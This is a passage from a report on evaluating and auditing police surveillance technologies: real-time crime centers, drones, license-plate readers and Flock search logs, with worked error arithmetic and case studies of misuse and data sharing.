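| All, including drug and weapons offenses | 11% | From about 34 to 38 of every 100 |

The gains are modest, and those for violent and property crime are fragile. Almost half of the cleared violent crimes other than homicides, and about a quarter of the cleared property crimes, were exceptional clearances. When Arietti removed them, neither gain was still statistically significant. The violent-crime gain also lost significance in models with fewer neighborhood controls. Arietti argues that exceptional clearances belong in the count because they require the same standard of evidence as arrests. But an auditor should still ask for separate arrest figures, since a department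 can change how readily it closes cases by exception.

The overall gain held up without the exceptional clearances, but it could reflect more drug and weapons arrests rather than more solved robberies. Officers usually discover a drug or weapons offense by catching the person, so more of these arrests would raise the overall clearance rate. Consistent with this, police cleared about 91 percent of the offenses that are in the overall category but not in the other two, calculated by subtraction from Arietti's monthly averages.

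A Miami study compared cases instead of districts. It compared 648 violent crimes that the city's crime center had worked on with a random sample that it had not. According to Arietti's summary, the assisted cases had 66 percent better odds of being cleared, but police took about as long to clear them as the others. If police normally clear 40 of every 100 cases, 66 percent better odds would mean clearing about 53, which is about a third more cases rather than 66 percent more.

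That is still a large gain, probably too large to credit entirely to the center. Miami's analysts took on cases when officers or dispatchers asked for help, or when the analysts spotted something on a camera. Officers are more likely to ask for help when there is a car to trace or a camera nearby, and such cases are easier to solve. The researchers adjusted for neighborhood, type of crime and case characteristics, but they could not account for everything an officer notices before asking for help. Chicago's smaller figure comes from all cases in a district, including those its center did not work on.

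*An Extended Impact Evaluation of Real-Time Crime Center (RTCC) Technologies* (Guerette, Przeszlowski and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up published two years after the first Miami study, lists six authors. Three of their names match, to within a letter, those of police staff whom the first study thanked for developing and maintaining the center. The Miami research, like Tallahassee's, is best treated as a partnership with police.

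Total crime is even harder to use as a measure. RAND researchers linked Chicago's centers to falls in crime of 3 to 17 percent. Baltimore opened four district centers on Chicago's model in 2018, and recorded crime generally rose there relative to similar places, especially crimes against people and crimes outdoors. The most likely explanation is that police noticed more of the crime that was already happening. A rise in recorded crime could therefore mean that a center is working, so a department can claim success whether crime rises or falls unless it commits in advance to which result would count.

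The University of Chicago Crime Lab is evaluating a newer type of technology center that Chicago detectives use for homicides and nonfatal shootings. Arietti had too few of those cases to analyze separately.

### What drones speed up

In announcements about first-responder drones, police tend to conflate how quickly a drone arrives, how often it makes sending officers unnecessary and how often it helps with an arrest. A program can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

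| Program | Arrival | No officer needed | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, California (police data) | 3.5 minutes on top-priority calls, about 8 for patrol | Officers released before arriving on 25% of calls | Assisted in 3,038 over more than 20,000 calls |
| Schenectady, New York (police dashboard) | Ahead of patrol on 868 of 1,529 flights | 497 calls | Supported 84 |
| Montgomery County, Maryland (randomized trial) | Median 4.6 minutes, 12.3 for patrol | 19.5% of 652 deployments | Not reported |

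NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* gives the figures for Chula Vista's arrival times and freed-up officers, and Government Technology took the arrest figures from the city's public data. The Schenectady figures come from the drone maker Brinc's *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026).

Drone arrival times depend heavily on when the clock starts. Montgomery County's dashboard showed an average of just over one minute, according to WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024), while the trial's median was 4.6 minutes from the call. The dashboard probably measures from launch. NationGraph nevertheless compared the county's 64 seconds with a national average of about seven minutes for a patrol car.

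Oceanside police are adding two drones after their pilot program, Police1 reported. Any claim that the pilot halved response times should specify whether it refers to drones or officers, because a drone can find a stabbing victim but cannot stop the bleeding. Departments should publish drone and officer arrival times separately, both measured from when the call came in.

The strongest evidence so far comes from a Montgomery County trial that the University of South Carolina calls the world's first randomized trial of first-responder drones. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the university who spent 20 years as a police officer in Salt Lake City, ran it with the county's police from December 2025 to April 2026. When police sent both a drone and a patrol car, the drone arrived first nearly 74 percent of the time, according to the university's *Early research on drones used as first responders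 reveals potential*.

The county's drones arrive sooner than patrol officers only partly because they fly. Their pilots also listen to 911 calls live and can launch before a dispatcher has processed the call, and almost half of the drones arrived before any officer had been sent. Much of the 12.3 minutes for patrol may therefore be spent waiting for a free officer. Letting patrol officers hear calls live might cut some of that wait at much lower cost.

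Mourtgos also found that response times improved on calls where police did not use drones, which the university presents as a sign that drones lighten officers' workload. That explanation needs more support because the drones closed only about 127 calls in five months, fewer than one a day, though they may also have let officers leave other calls sooner. The university's account leaves out how large the improvement was and whether the study randomly assigned drones by call, hour or day. Mourtgos left officer workload, use of force and cost to a second study, with a large urban department, and expected to publish it in summer 2026.

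Closing calls without sending an officer is the benefit that a short-staffed department can most easily turn into money, but how often it happens varies widely. The rate was 10 percent in the first six months of the Los Angeles pilot program, while in Schenectady it is about a third of all flights. The cities may send drones to different calls, or count differently. A drone pilot who sees nothing and cancels the patrol car may have found a false alarm, or may have looked at the wrong side of the building. To measure how often pilots are wrong, a department could still send an officer to a random one in ten of the calls they want to close.

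Arrest totals are the weakest of the three measures. Chula Vista's 3,038 arrests come to about 15 for every 100 calls and Schenectady's 84 to about 5 for every 100 flights, but officers might have made an "assisted" arrest without the drone. A fairer test would compare calls that got a drone with similar calls that came in while every drone was already flying. If both groups have the same arrest rate, the drones are not increasing arrests.

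San Francisco police designed their own trial. Coles (2026) registered it in *Trial Phoenix* before it began, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result later. From May 18 to August 31, 2026, drones were to handle some lower-priority calls in one police district, with a second district as a comparison. For each eligible call, the pilot would flip a coin to decide whether to launch. The planned measures were response time, total time to clear a call, how calls ended and officer safety.

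The design is much better than a citywide before-and-after figure, but the department is testing its own program. A pilot who dislikes the result of a coin flip can flip again, so a computer should make and record the random assignments. Three months is too short to learn much about officer injuries, which are uncommon on such calls. The registry entry, last updated on April 1, gives no results.

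### Costs that nobody counted

None of this research measured wrongful stops. According to Stults and colleagues, Tallahassee's analysts reviewed 68,422 plate-reader alerts in 2025, ran 25,724 searches on people and made 637 face-matching searches. The analysts also logged 763 arrests and the recovery of 119 stolen vehicles and 22 stolen plates. Even if every arrest and recovery had started with a plate alert, more than 98 percent of the reviewed alerts led to neither. Many of those alerts may have been correct, with no officer close enough to act. The evaluation does not show how many led officers to stop the wrong car. Officers could supply that number by recording, after each stop based on a tip from the center, whether they had found the person or vehicle they were looking for.

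Drones also record people who have nothing to do with the call. Schenectady's flights averaged 14 minutes and totaled about 357 hours, passing over streets and backyards on the way out and back. An auditor could watch a random sample of flights and count the bystanders and homes clearly visible in each. This count matters most for flights that accomplish little, and leaked footage from San Francisco suggests that some accomplish nothing. The count should fall if police point the camera at the horizon until the drone arrives, as some departments require.

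Compliance with the rules is the easiest of the three to check, but it was missing too. Misuse can continue in a center that performs well on every measure above, because an officer who looks up an ex-partner's car does not lower the clearance rate. The Tallahassee researchers had the analysts' activity logs. If they had also had the reasons for a few hundred randomly chosen searches, they could have reported how many were legitimate alongside the car theft results.

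## Finding the risks that appear when alerts launch drones

Officers in New York usually spend about half an hour on a gunshot alert they cannot explain, and little remains afterward except a line in the dispatch log. Police there already send drones to some gunshot alerts. A drone takes up far less police time, but it can film the streets on its way, read license plates and store video for later searches. An auditor of such a system has to check what each flight collected and what police did with it, as well as whether the alert was right.

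### Flights that cost little to add

Most of the cost of a drone program is fixed. Chula Vista spends $1.5 million a year on maintenance and personnel, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program*. It flew about 5,000 missions between July 2024 and May 2026, an average of roughly $550 each. But the pilots' salaries are the same whether a drone flies ten times a day or twenty, so an extra flight costs little beyond battery charge and wear.

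When only officers can respond, a dispatcher has to decide whether a doubtful alert justifies taking one off another call. Some weak alerts therefore get no response, but a drone waiting in a dock makes it easier to respond to them. In Chula Vista, drones went to about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, according to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, though the city also added launch sites over that period.

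A department can reverse this growth. Sergeant Anthony Molina told Government Technology that Chula Vista police had reduced the types of calls drones respond to, partly because of privacy concerns. The Chula Vista Police Department's (2026) published milestones are consistent with his account. Missions fell from an average of about 360 a month between March 2022 and July 2024 to about 230 a month from then until May 2026.

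### One pilot, several drones

In Omaha, one pilot may fly four drones, and drone companies want such arrangements to become normal. *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* (Karp, 2026) quotes Keith Kauffman, Flock's director of drone strategy: "One person, one butt in the seat, multiple drones in multiple locations." Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, also expects agencies to expand without an operator for every drone (Lawrence, 2026, *5 changes that will define the next generation of DFR*).

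Staffing limits how much a department can film. If flights average 14 minutes, as they do in Schenectady, a pilot can complete at most about 43 in a ten-hour shift when flying one drone at a time, or about 171 when flying four at once.

That pilot can also give each video feed only about 15 seconds of every minute. The pilot is best placed to notice that a "gun" is a phone, that the camera is pointing into a bedroom or that the software has misread a plate. In training, departments could stage scenes with a hidden weapon, a harmless lookalike and an injured person, then count what the same pilots miss with one, two and four drones. The flight log should also record how many aircraft the pilot was supervising, so auditors can compare mistakes on busy and quiet shifts.

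### Filming between the dock and the scene

In 2024 *WIRED* published an analysis of whom Chula Vista's police drones fly over. It covered 10,000 flights from July 2021 to September 2023, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024), and more than 22 million flight coordinates, according to DroneXL (2024). The average flight passed over 13 census blocks and potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the drone's camera.

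Across 10,000 flights in a city of about 275,000 people, that comes to roughly 170 passes over the average resident's block in 27 months, or one every five days. This is an estimate of how often residents could have been filmed. The true number could be lower, because many residents would have been indoors or at work, or the camera may have been pointing elsewhere. It could also be higher, because a zoom lens can film a yard several blocks from the flight path.

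*WIRED* also found that people in the poorer, largely immigrant west side were exposed to drones far more often than people in the wealthier east. Police attributed the difference to higher crime in the west. The department's history partly supports this explanation. In 2019, its two launch sites covered about a third of the city's area but nearly 70 percent of its priority calls. More calls would explain why drones fly to the west side, but would not justify recording people who live along the route.

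An auditor can count, for each block, how many flights ended there and how many only passed over. If a block has few calls but many flights passing over it, the department could move a drone dock or route drones along a main road.

For about one in ten flights, or around 1,000, *WIRED* found no stated purpose that it could tie to a 911 call. The department says its drones respond to calls and do not patrol. Molina told *Government Technology* that the label "unknown problem" had confused people, because it can mean a caller who screams and says nothing else. Police have been changing the labels, but a clearer label doesn't link a flight to a call.

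The camera's direction matters as much as the drone's route. A former member of the city's technology and privacy task force wrote in a CalMatters commentary (2024) that a senior officer had assured the group that cameras tilt upward on the way to an incident. By default, pilots also point the camera at the horizon on the way back. This would keep the yards directly below out of the picture, but not the houses ahead.

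Residents have had no way to confirm the promise. Pilots record throughout each flight, and the city has fought to withhold the video since a newspaper publisher sued for it in 2021. An appeals court later overturned a ruling that the footage was exempt from the state's public-records law. An auditor could check the promise without publishing any footage. Drones commonly log the camera's angle along with their position, so software could scan every flight for moments when the camera pointed down before the drone arrived.

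Police elsewhere have made promises that don't close this gap. A lieutenant in Huntington Beach, California, said the city's drones would record only when responding to an emergency call, according to LAist. That rules out patrols, but the drone still passes over other people's homes on the way to the emergency. Complaints are a poor measure of the problem because people usually don't realize a drone is overhead, as Molina said of domestic violence calls.

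### Searching the video later

Drone video that helps officers during one incident becomes part of a searchable database if police store it. In March 2026, the city council in Stockton, California, approved expanding its Flock contract by more than $3 million. Officials presented the expansion as six drones that could reach calls within minutes, but the contract also included FreeForm, an AI tool that searches plate-reader images and video streams for whatever an officer describes in ordinary words, according to Stocktonia (2026). An officer could search for a man in a red jacket or a truck with a ladder, and the results could include people whom a drone filmed by chance.

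Sarah Hamid of EFF told Stocktonia that drones take cities "from tracking cars to recording people, homes, and gatherings from the air." Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, replied that its drones fly only in response to specific calls, that the public can see every flight on a dashboard, that the company logs every search and that police own the data. Those safeguards make misuse easier to find if someone reads the logs, but they do not limit what an officer may look for in video from an unrelated call.

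The longer police keep drone video, the more there is to search. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board asked the city to cut the draft policy's retention period from 60 days to seven, except for evidence. It reasoned that finding a fleeing suspect or confirming that a call needs no officers requires live video but no archive. At Chula Vista's 2023 pace of about 13 flights a day, a 60-day archive would hold about 760 flights and a seven-day archive about 90. Under the shorter limit, a detective who learns of a crime on the tenth day would find the video gone. Minnesota still requires police to delete drone video within seven days unless it is part of an active investigation.

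### Abilities that arrive after the vote

Flock's drones gained the ability to read license plates in 2025. Rahul Sidhu, the company's vice president of aviation, told potential police customers that the drones were "flying LPR [license plate reader] cameras as well". EFF warned that some governments might not realize that approving a Flock drone could also mean approving an airborne plate reader. Not every Flock drone was using the feature, but police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to turn it on. Flock declined to answer EFF's questions.

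McNabb (2026) points out in *Powerful Public Safety Technology Needs Powerful Guardrails* that a fixed plate reader records the cars that pass one point, whereas one on a drone can move through a community and change its view. A council can ask for a map of fixed readers and debate each location, but a drone could read the plates of cars in driveways, at a protest or behind a clinic. Flock's Alpha drone can read a plate from up to 2,000 feet away, according to TechSpot. A buyer should ask how often it misreads plates at that distance, in poor light and from a steep angle.

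Drones are likely to gain capabilities beyond plate reading. Flock says its drones can also carry audio sensors that distinguish gunshots from car crashes, so a drone sent out by one alert could trigger another. Drone makers and police departments have discussed adding weapons and cell-site simulators, which trick phones into connecting to them.

Departments may add capabilities without telling the public. Axios' *San Diego police quietly signed new Flock tech deal* (2026) reported that San Diego police had quietly signed up to try Nova, a Flock product that lets officers search several databases at once. Police said that they had not activated Nova, that it would not have drawn on plate-reader data, and that they did not have to notify the public if they started using it. A supplier can also change a system without telling the police. In Mountain View, California, city officials said Flock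 had turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's permission or knowledge.

A council can require new features to arrive switched off and stay off until it votes on them. The department would keep a dated list of every feature in use, and an auditor would compare it with the list the council approved. The auditor can also check directly for plate readers on drones by searching the plate database for records whose coordinates match no fixed camera or patrol car.

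### How errors compound

Plate reading matters most when alerts launch the drones, because errors in one system then create more chances for errors in another. This example shows how. It starts from New York's June 2023 result, in which police confirmed 13 percent of gunshot alerts. The other numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow:

- Police send a drone to each of 1,000 alerts, and officers later confirm 130 shootings.
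- The plate reader runs throughout each flight and reads 100 plates.
- One plate in 2,000 belongs to a wanted car, and the reader catches every one.
- One read in 1,000 wrongly matches the hot list.

| Scenes | Flights | Plates read | Real hits | Wrong hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | 870 | 87,000 | 43.5 | 87 |
| Confirmed | 130 | 13,000 | 6.5 | 13 |
| All | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50 | 100 |

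Two of every three hits are wrong. The software flags 87 innocent drivers at the 870 unconfirmed scenes. They had nothing to do with the alerts, even if some of those alerts were real shootings.

Halving the number of flights would halve the number of wrong hits, but two-thirds of hits would still be wrong. That share depends only on how common wanted cars are and how often the software matches a plate wrongly. If the software wrongly matched one plate in 5,000, about 29 percent of hits would be wrong. If it still wrongly matched one in 1,000 but only one car in 5,000 was wanted, 83 percent would be wrong.

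Combining alerts can also make weak evidence look strong. An officer who hears "shots fired" and then "wanted vehicle nearby" may take the second message as support for the first and approach the car with a gun drawn. In the example, only six or seven of the 150 hits involve both a confirmed shooting and a car that police actually want. The real share could be higher, since people fleeing a shooting may be more likely to drive stolen cars, but the two messages come from separate systems and neither confirms the other.

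A second check helps a great deal. Suppose someone compares each hit with the photograph and asks a dispatcher whether the listing is current. If this removes nine in ten wrong hits and wrongly rejects one real hit in 20, about nine wrong hits and 41 real ones remain at the unconfirmed scenes, so about one hit in six is wrong. If a hurried check catches only half the wrong hits, just over half of the remaining hits are wrong.

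The check works best when it uses new information. A pilot watching four screens who glances at the same blurred image the software used may well repeat the software's mistake.

Keeping the plate reader off until the drone arrives would cut errors without relying on anyone's attention. If ten of the 100 plates on each flight are at the scene, wrong hits at the unconfirmed scenes would fall from 87 to about nine before any check, and to about one after a good check. Police would lose about 39 real hits on wanted cars that the drone passed on its way.

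### Roermond's risk scores for cars

Gunshot alerts report an event, but police in the Dutch city of Roermond acted on alerts that predicted crimes. The Sensing Project, which ran from January 2019 to October 2020 according to the Taipei Times (2021), was meant to prevent shoplifting and pickpocketing. Cameras and other sensors in and around the city recorded the make, color and route of passing cars. Software used this information to give each car a risk score, an estimate of how likely it was that the people inside were coming to steal at the shopping center. When a car scored high, police tried to intercept it and check the identity of everyone in it.

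Amnesty International's *We Sense Trouble* (2020) found that the profiles were too general to be useful. A German car with several passengers heading for the shopping center could fit one, so the system produced many false positives. Police never analyzed most of the scores and kept poor records of the stops. They admitted that the project's design kept them from properly measuring whether it prevented theft.

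The errors fell more heavily on some groups of drivers than others. The project targeted "mobile banditry", a police term for theft that officers associated mainly with Eastern Europeans and, in Roermond, with Roma. Some of the score's indicators, including Eastern European license plates, singled out those people. Police presented the system as neutral and based on crime statistics. Amnesty called it discrimination by design, because the choice of target determined who would score high and left out thieves of other backgrounds.

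Amnesty, a campaigning organization, worked from public documents, media reports and an interview with two senior officers. It had no stop records from which to count the errors, and its report shows that police could hardly have counted them either. Drivers stopped without cause would also have struggled to prove it, because police relied on a traffic law that lets them stop cars to check compliance with road rules.

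Roermond's police used patrol cars for the stops, so the number of officers limited how many drivers they could follow up on. Drones would let police follow more drivers, who might never find out they were being watched. Video of those drivers could also become data for the next round of scores, much as patrols can shape the crime data used in forecasts. A use policy can prevent this by letting drones launch only for a reported event, such as a 911 call or a gunshot alert, and never for a score.

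### When a drone prevents harm

Drones have made some dangerous police responses safer. In 2019, people in Chula Vista reported a man waving what looked like a gun. A drone arrived in about 90 seconds, and before officers reached the man, its pilot saw him light a cigarette with the object. The department believes this may have saved the man's life. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has described a similar call in the Dallas–Fort Worth area, in which a woman mistook a lighter for a gun.

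Drones can also correct an alert's location. In October 2023, callers gave the wrong location for a burning car beside a freeway near Chula Vista. The drone's pilot found the car and guided officers to it, who pulled out the driver moments before flames engulfed it.

Police and a supplier chose to publicize these successes. They don't publicize the opposite mistake, in which a pilot sees a phone and reports a gun, though it could easily happen from hundreds of feet up. Totals are more informative. Chula Vista police say drones made a patrol response unnecessary in 4,629 of just over 25,000 missions, or about 18 percent. Flock reports 20 percent for its own system.

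At Chula Vista's rate, the drones in the example would save officers about 160 of the 870 trips to unconfirmed scenes. At New York's average of 32 minutes for each unexplained alert, that would save about 85 hours of police time. Armed officers would also arrive expecting a gunman 160 fewer times. The rate for gunshot alerts may be lower, though, because a 911 caller usually describes a person to look for, whereas a gunshot alert gives only a location. A drone can spot teenagers with firecrackers or someone lying wounded, but it can seldom prove that nobody fired a shot, because a casing is less than an inch long and hard to see from the air.

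A drone can prevent those trips with a live view of the scene, without reading plates, filming the route or keeping the video for 60 days. A council can therefore accept the strongest argument for first-responder drones and still refuse the features that cause most of the errors in the example.

Plate reading is useful when police are looking for a particular car. In Redondo Beach, a drone found a suspected drunk driver's vehicle and confirmed its plate before officers arrived, the local newspaper Easy Reader reported. A match in such a search is far more likely to be right than one from scanning every car on the way, because the base rate is much higher when the pilot checks one car that already fits a report.

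The benefits also depend on whether officers would have gone to the alert without the drone. If so, the drone may let them arrive better informed or stay away. Otherwise, the flight prevents no armed response and only adds to what police record.

### Records that would show which effect is larger

The Berkeley board listed measures that would settle part of this. It wants police to report how often a drone flight leads them to cancel or scale back a response, or to take no enforcement action. It also wants them to compare use of force, by level, in incidents with a drone and similar incidents without one, and to map flights by census tract or council district alongside residents' demographics. The list omits automatic alerts, plate hits and the number of drones per pilot, so a department that connects its systems needs to add those.

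| Record | Sign that drones reduce harm | Sign that drones add to it |
|---|---|---|
| What launched the flight, and whether an officer would have gone anyway | Most flights replace or precede a visit | Most flights go where no officer would have gone |
| Responses canceled or scaled back, with a random sample that officers visit anyway | Officers in the sample rarely find anything the pilot missed | They find victims, weapons or evidence |
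| Force and injuries on similar calls with and without a drone | Lower with a drone | The same or higher with a drone |
| Plate hits, second checks and stops | Few stops, nearly all of the right car | Many hits unrelated to the call, or stops of the wrong car |
| Passes over each block, and camera angle on the way | Passes follow calls, with the camera up | Many passes over blocks with few calls, or the camera down |
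| Drones per pilot | Missed details don't increase with more drones | They do |
| Later searches of stored video | Rare, and about the original call | Frequent, and about something else |

Police use serious force on a small share of calls, so one city may need several years of records, or figures pooled with other cities, before a difference between calls with and without drones can be distinguished from chance. If police tend to send drones to the most dangerous calls, force may also be more common on calls with drones, even if the drones reduce it.

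Federal drone rules cover only air safety, so a council that wants these records has to write them into the use policy and the contract.

The hardest information to collect is whether an officer would have gone anyway, because it is tempting to say yes after a flight that finds nothing. The dispatcher should record the answer before the drone arrives, while nobody knows what it will find.

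## Checking searches and data sharing for uses beyond the stated purpose

Police can search plate scans and drone video long after they were recorded, and mission creep often happens in those later searches. For example, a city may approve cameras to find stolen cars, and an officer may then use them to follow his ex-wife or to locate someone for immigration agents. So far, most outside checks of such searches have concerned plate readers, especially Flock's. The company's more than 120,000 cameras record about 20 billion scans a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Departments can let agencies in other cities and states search their cameras' scans.

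### Getting the records

Flock gives each department two logs a month. The organization audit lists searches by the department's own staff, and the network audit lists searches of its cameras by outside agencies. Both include the user and agency, the date, the time period searched, the number of cameras searched, the plate, the stated reason and any case number, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights.

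An auditor should also ask for the list of outside agencies with access, the record of changes to sharing settings, the dates when staff left or went on leave, and the plates that officers added to hot lists. Alerts from these lists let an officer follow a car without running a search. In Florida, a sheriff's deputy put an actress on a hot list and nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, drew that account from a police report and dashboard video.

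Some departments will not hand over the logs. In 2025, the University of Washington researchers requested them from 48 agencies in the state and received records from 35. Sedro-Woolley replied that it had never run the reports, so "no records exist." Five other cities withheld their network audits, arguing that reports their staff had not reviewed were not public records. Under that argument, a department can avoid outside scrutiny by neglecting its own logs. A council can prevent this by requiring police to export both logs every month and keep them.

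Short retention periods create a deadline for auditors. Austin, Texas, deletes plate scans after seven days, and police staff did not always copy the anonymous counts in time. This left gaps of half a day to several weeks, so auditors could not verify the department's estimate of 75 million scans in nine months, according to the Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025). Police now receive the data automatically each week. Search logs contain no travel histories, so a city can keep them for years while deleting the scans quickly.

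### Sorting the stated reasons

*Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (August 2026) is the most detailed published account of how to examine these logs. It comes from the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, a panel of residents in the county south of San Francisco. The panel read the organization audits by eye, since each had at most a few hundred rows. Network audits could exceed 25,000 rows a month, so the panel loaded them into a database.

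In 2025, 13.1 percent of California agencies' searches of one department's cameras listed only "Investigation" as the reason. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be about 3,300 a month that nobody could judge from the log. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons, "cj," "stolen" and "inv," accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed, according to the Institute for Justice, which is suing the city.

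An auditor can sort the reasons users enter for searches into four groups: a specific crime or case, a vague term, a use the policy forbids, and a blank or nonsense entry. The auditor should then calculate each group's share for every agency and user, because an average can hide one officer who never gives a real reason. Ambiguous words need a closer look. For example, "warrant" could mean a judge's warrant or an administrative one from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which no judge has signed.

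Software can improve the way officers record their reasons for searches without making those reasons more truthful. In June 2025 Flock began blocking searches whose stated reason local law forbids, but officers found that it would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe," according to the ACLU. In December Flock required officers to choose an offense from a list. An officer who once typed "ICE" may now pick "theft," so a fall in immigration-related reasons since 2025 doesn't prove that immigration searches have fallen.

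### Comparing the sharing list with the log

Police often share license plate data with more outside agencies than residents would expect. In San Mateo County in April 2026, the number ranged from three in Woodside to 357 in Burlingame. Several departments had sensible criteria, such as sharing only with adjacent counties, but none had a written policy that set criteria for sharing within California. The grand jury found no current sharing outside the state. However, 12 of the 16 operators whose lists it could check shared data with security staff at one or both of two private universities, Stanford and the University of the Pacific. California law lets police share plate data only with public agencies, and the records did not show that the universities' security staff qualified.

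The auditor should check that every agency in the network audit is on the sharing list. The University of Washington researchers did this and found that at least eight Washington agencies had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol in 2025. Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten departments that had not explicitly agreed to share with it. Between May and August it made thousands of searches, giving reasons that included "immigration," "USBP" and "targeting." Washington law bars local police from spending their resources on civil immigration enforcement.

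Flock Safety replied in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that it never shares data without a customer's knowledge or permission and that the researchers had not contacted it. FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report states federal immigration agencies accessing WA police cams* quotes the company as saying there is "no 'back door' into Flock."

The ten departments may have turned on nationwide sharing by checking one box, without realizing that it included Border Patrol. The researchers' records did not show whether the departments had turned it on, but Flock logs changes to settings, so an auditor with those logs could find out. Either way, Flock is partly responsible. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted in August 2025 that the system lacked separate permissions for federal users, which made it harder for departments to see whom they were letting in. Some Washington departments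 said the report had surprised them and shut off nationwide access, KUOW reported.

That admission followed an audit in Illinois, which bars the use of plate data for immigration enforcement and for investigating out-of-state abortions. Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began the audit in June 2025, after Texas police searched more than 83,000 cameras, some of them in Illinois, for a woman they said had ended her own pregnancy. His office sampled 12 police agencies and found that US Customs and Border Protection had gained access to Illinois data through a pilot program. Flock's leaders had not known about the program, according to a statement from the office quoted by Wednesday Journal. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide.

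The audit also found 262 searches for immigration purposes through cameras in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. Flock spokesperson Holly Beilin told Illinois Times that the company had not broken the law, that border officials may have been investigating human trafficking, and that police departments are responsible for how they share their data. The audit sampled 12 agencies, which was enough to reveal the pilot program but not how common such searches were across the state.

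### Matching searches to cases

An auditor has to open the case file to learn whether the stated reason for a search is true. The auditor checks that the case existed at the time, that the plate or vehicle appears in it, that the officer had a role in it, and that the policy allows searches for that offense. A case number alone proves little, because an officer can enter the number of a real case and search for an unrelated car. When another agency ran the search, the auditor has to ask that agency for the details, since California police departments have no common case system. A council could stop sharing data with agencies that refuse.

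Suppose outside agencies search a city's cameras 25,000 times in a month, and the auditor checks 300 of those searches at random. If all 300 have a proper case behind them, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the month's searches lack one, but nearly 250 searches could still be improper.

Random samples are good for measuring sloppy records but poor at finding rare misuse. San Francisco police found 299 improper searches in about a year, or 0.005 percent of the total, which implies roughly six million searches. An auditor who drew 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 5 percent chance of seeing even one of the 299. To find rare misuse, the auditor should also check the whole log for warning signs:

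- one user searching for the same plate on many different days
- searches by staff who were off duty, on leave or no longer employed
- plates that belong to employees, their relatives or former partners
- one login in use from two places at once
- searches of hundreds of agencies' cameras for a minor offense
- frequent searches by regional intelligence centers or members of federal task forces.

Checking searches against employment dates takes little effort. According to the Institute for Justice, an officer in Akron, Ohio, could still search Flock while on leave after fatally shooting a 15-year-old, and again during a later suspension.

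### Searches on someone else's behalf

A search log records which account ran a search, but not who asked for it or who received the results. The San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury uses the term "side-sharing" for running a search on behalf of an agency that has no access of its own, and warns that such a search can look entirely proper in the log.

San Francisco's 299 searches were of this kind. They appeared under the name of the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a California agency entitled to search the cameras. Analysts at the Western States Information Network had run them for federal and out-of-state agencies, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. Police found the searches during a routine check in May 2026 and cut off the center's access. Police said that neither ICE nor the Department of Homeland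 Security appeared to have made the requests.

Each search also covered the cameras of 531 to 763 other agencies, so hundreds of departments probably had the same searches in their own logs and could have found them first. Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, said the logs were "exactly what enabled SFPD to identify the issue." That is correct, but police took up to a year to find searches that the log had recorded from the start.

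When officers share passwords, the search log can name the wrong person. In Palos Heights, Illinois, a detective gave his Flock login to a federal drug agent on the same task force. The agent used it for immigration searches, including 28 searches of cameras in nearby Oak Park. The log appeared to show local police making the searches, and the agent's role came out only after the news outlet Unraveled obtained the group's text messages. The police chief said the department had disciplined the detective and changed its passwords.

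Two advocacy groups reported a similar problem in New York in August 2026. *S.T.O.P., LatinoJustice PRLDEF Report Finds NY Police Search Flock for ICE* (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026) says police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga ran searches explicitly related to ICE. Some gave reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)" when searching for drivers suspected of no crime. The groups also suspect that State Police, the state's intelligence center and police in Lancaster hid immigration searches behind generic labels. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests on search patterns, but the case files could confirm or refute it.

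A New York law banning formal and informal police cooperation with ICE took effect on the day of the report. The searches in the report came before the ban, when officers had less reason to disguise them. A later audit that only counts the word "immigration" in search logs could make the law look effective even if officers had just changed what they typed. The state attorney general's new enforcement office will need the power to inspect case files as well as the logs.

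### Audits that found compliance

Pasadena, California, and West St. Paul, Minnesota, both received good results in 2026. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) reports that the city's audit found no misuse and no federal access, and concluded that the searches served legitimate police purposes. The article does not name the auditor or give the number of searches the audit covered. Even if no federal agency accessed the system, local officers could have searched it on a federal agency's behalf.

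West St. Paul's audit is easier to judge because the auditor published what it did. Minnesota law requires an independent audit every two years, and the police department hired the Minnesota Security Consortium to check ten license plate cameras. The results appear in *West Saint Paul Police Department 2026 ALPR Audit (Flock System)* (2026). The auditor confirmed that the system deleted scans after 30 days, within the state's 60-day limit, and that police had closed the accounts of former staff. It also reviewed every sharing request from May 2026 and judged them all justifiable.

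That review relied on the justifications recorded in Flock, and the published summary describes no comparison with case files. The review could catch a justification like "la la la la" but not a believable false one. The auditor also concluded that police were using the cameras as "an effective law enforcement tool," although it checked nothing that measured the cameras' effect on crime.

Austin's auditor checked the police department's own audits. Three quarterly reviews were mostly accurate, but some searches lacked a case number or a reason, and police had no fixed schedule for checking them. The department now requires officers to choose a reason from a list. The auditor also read all 286 forms that officers completed after stops based on plate alerts and found no unjustified stops, though this finding depends on the officers' own accounts.

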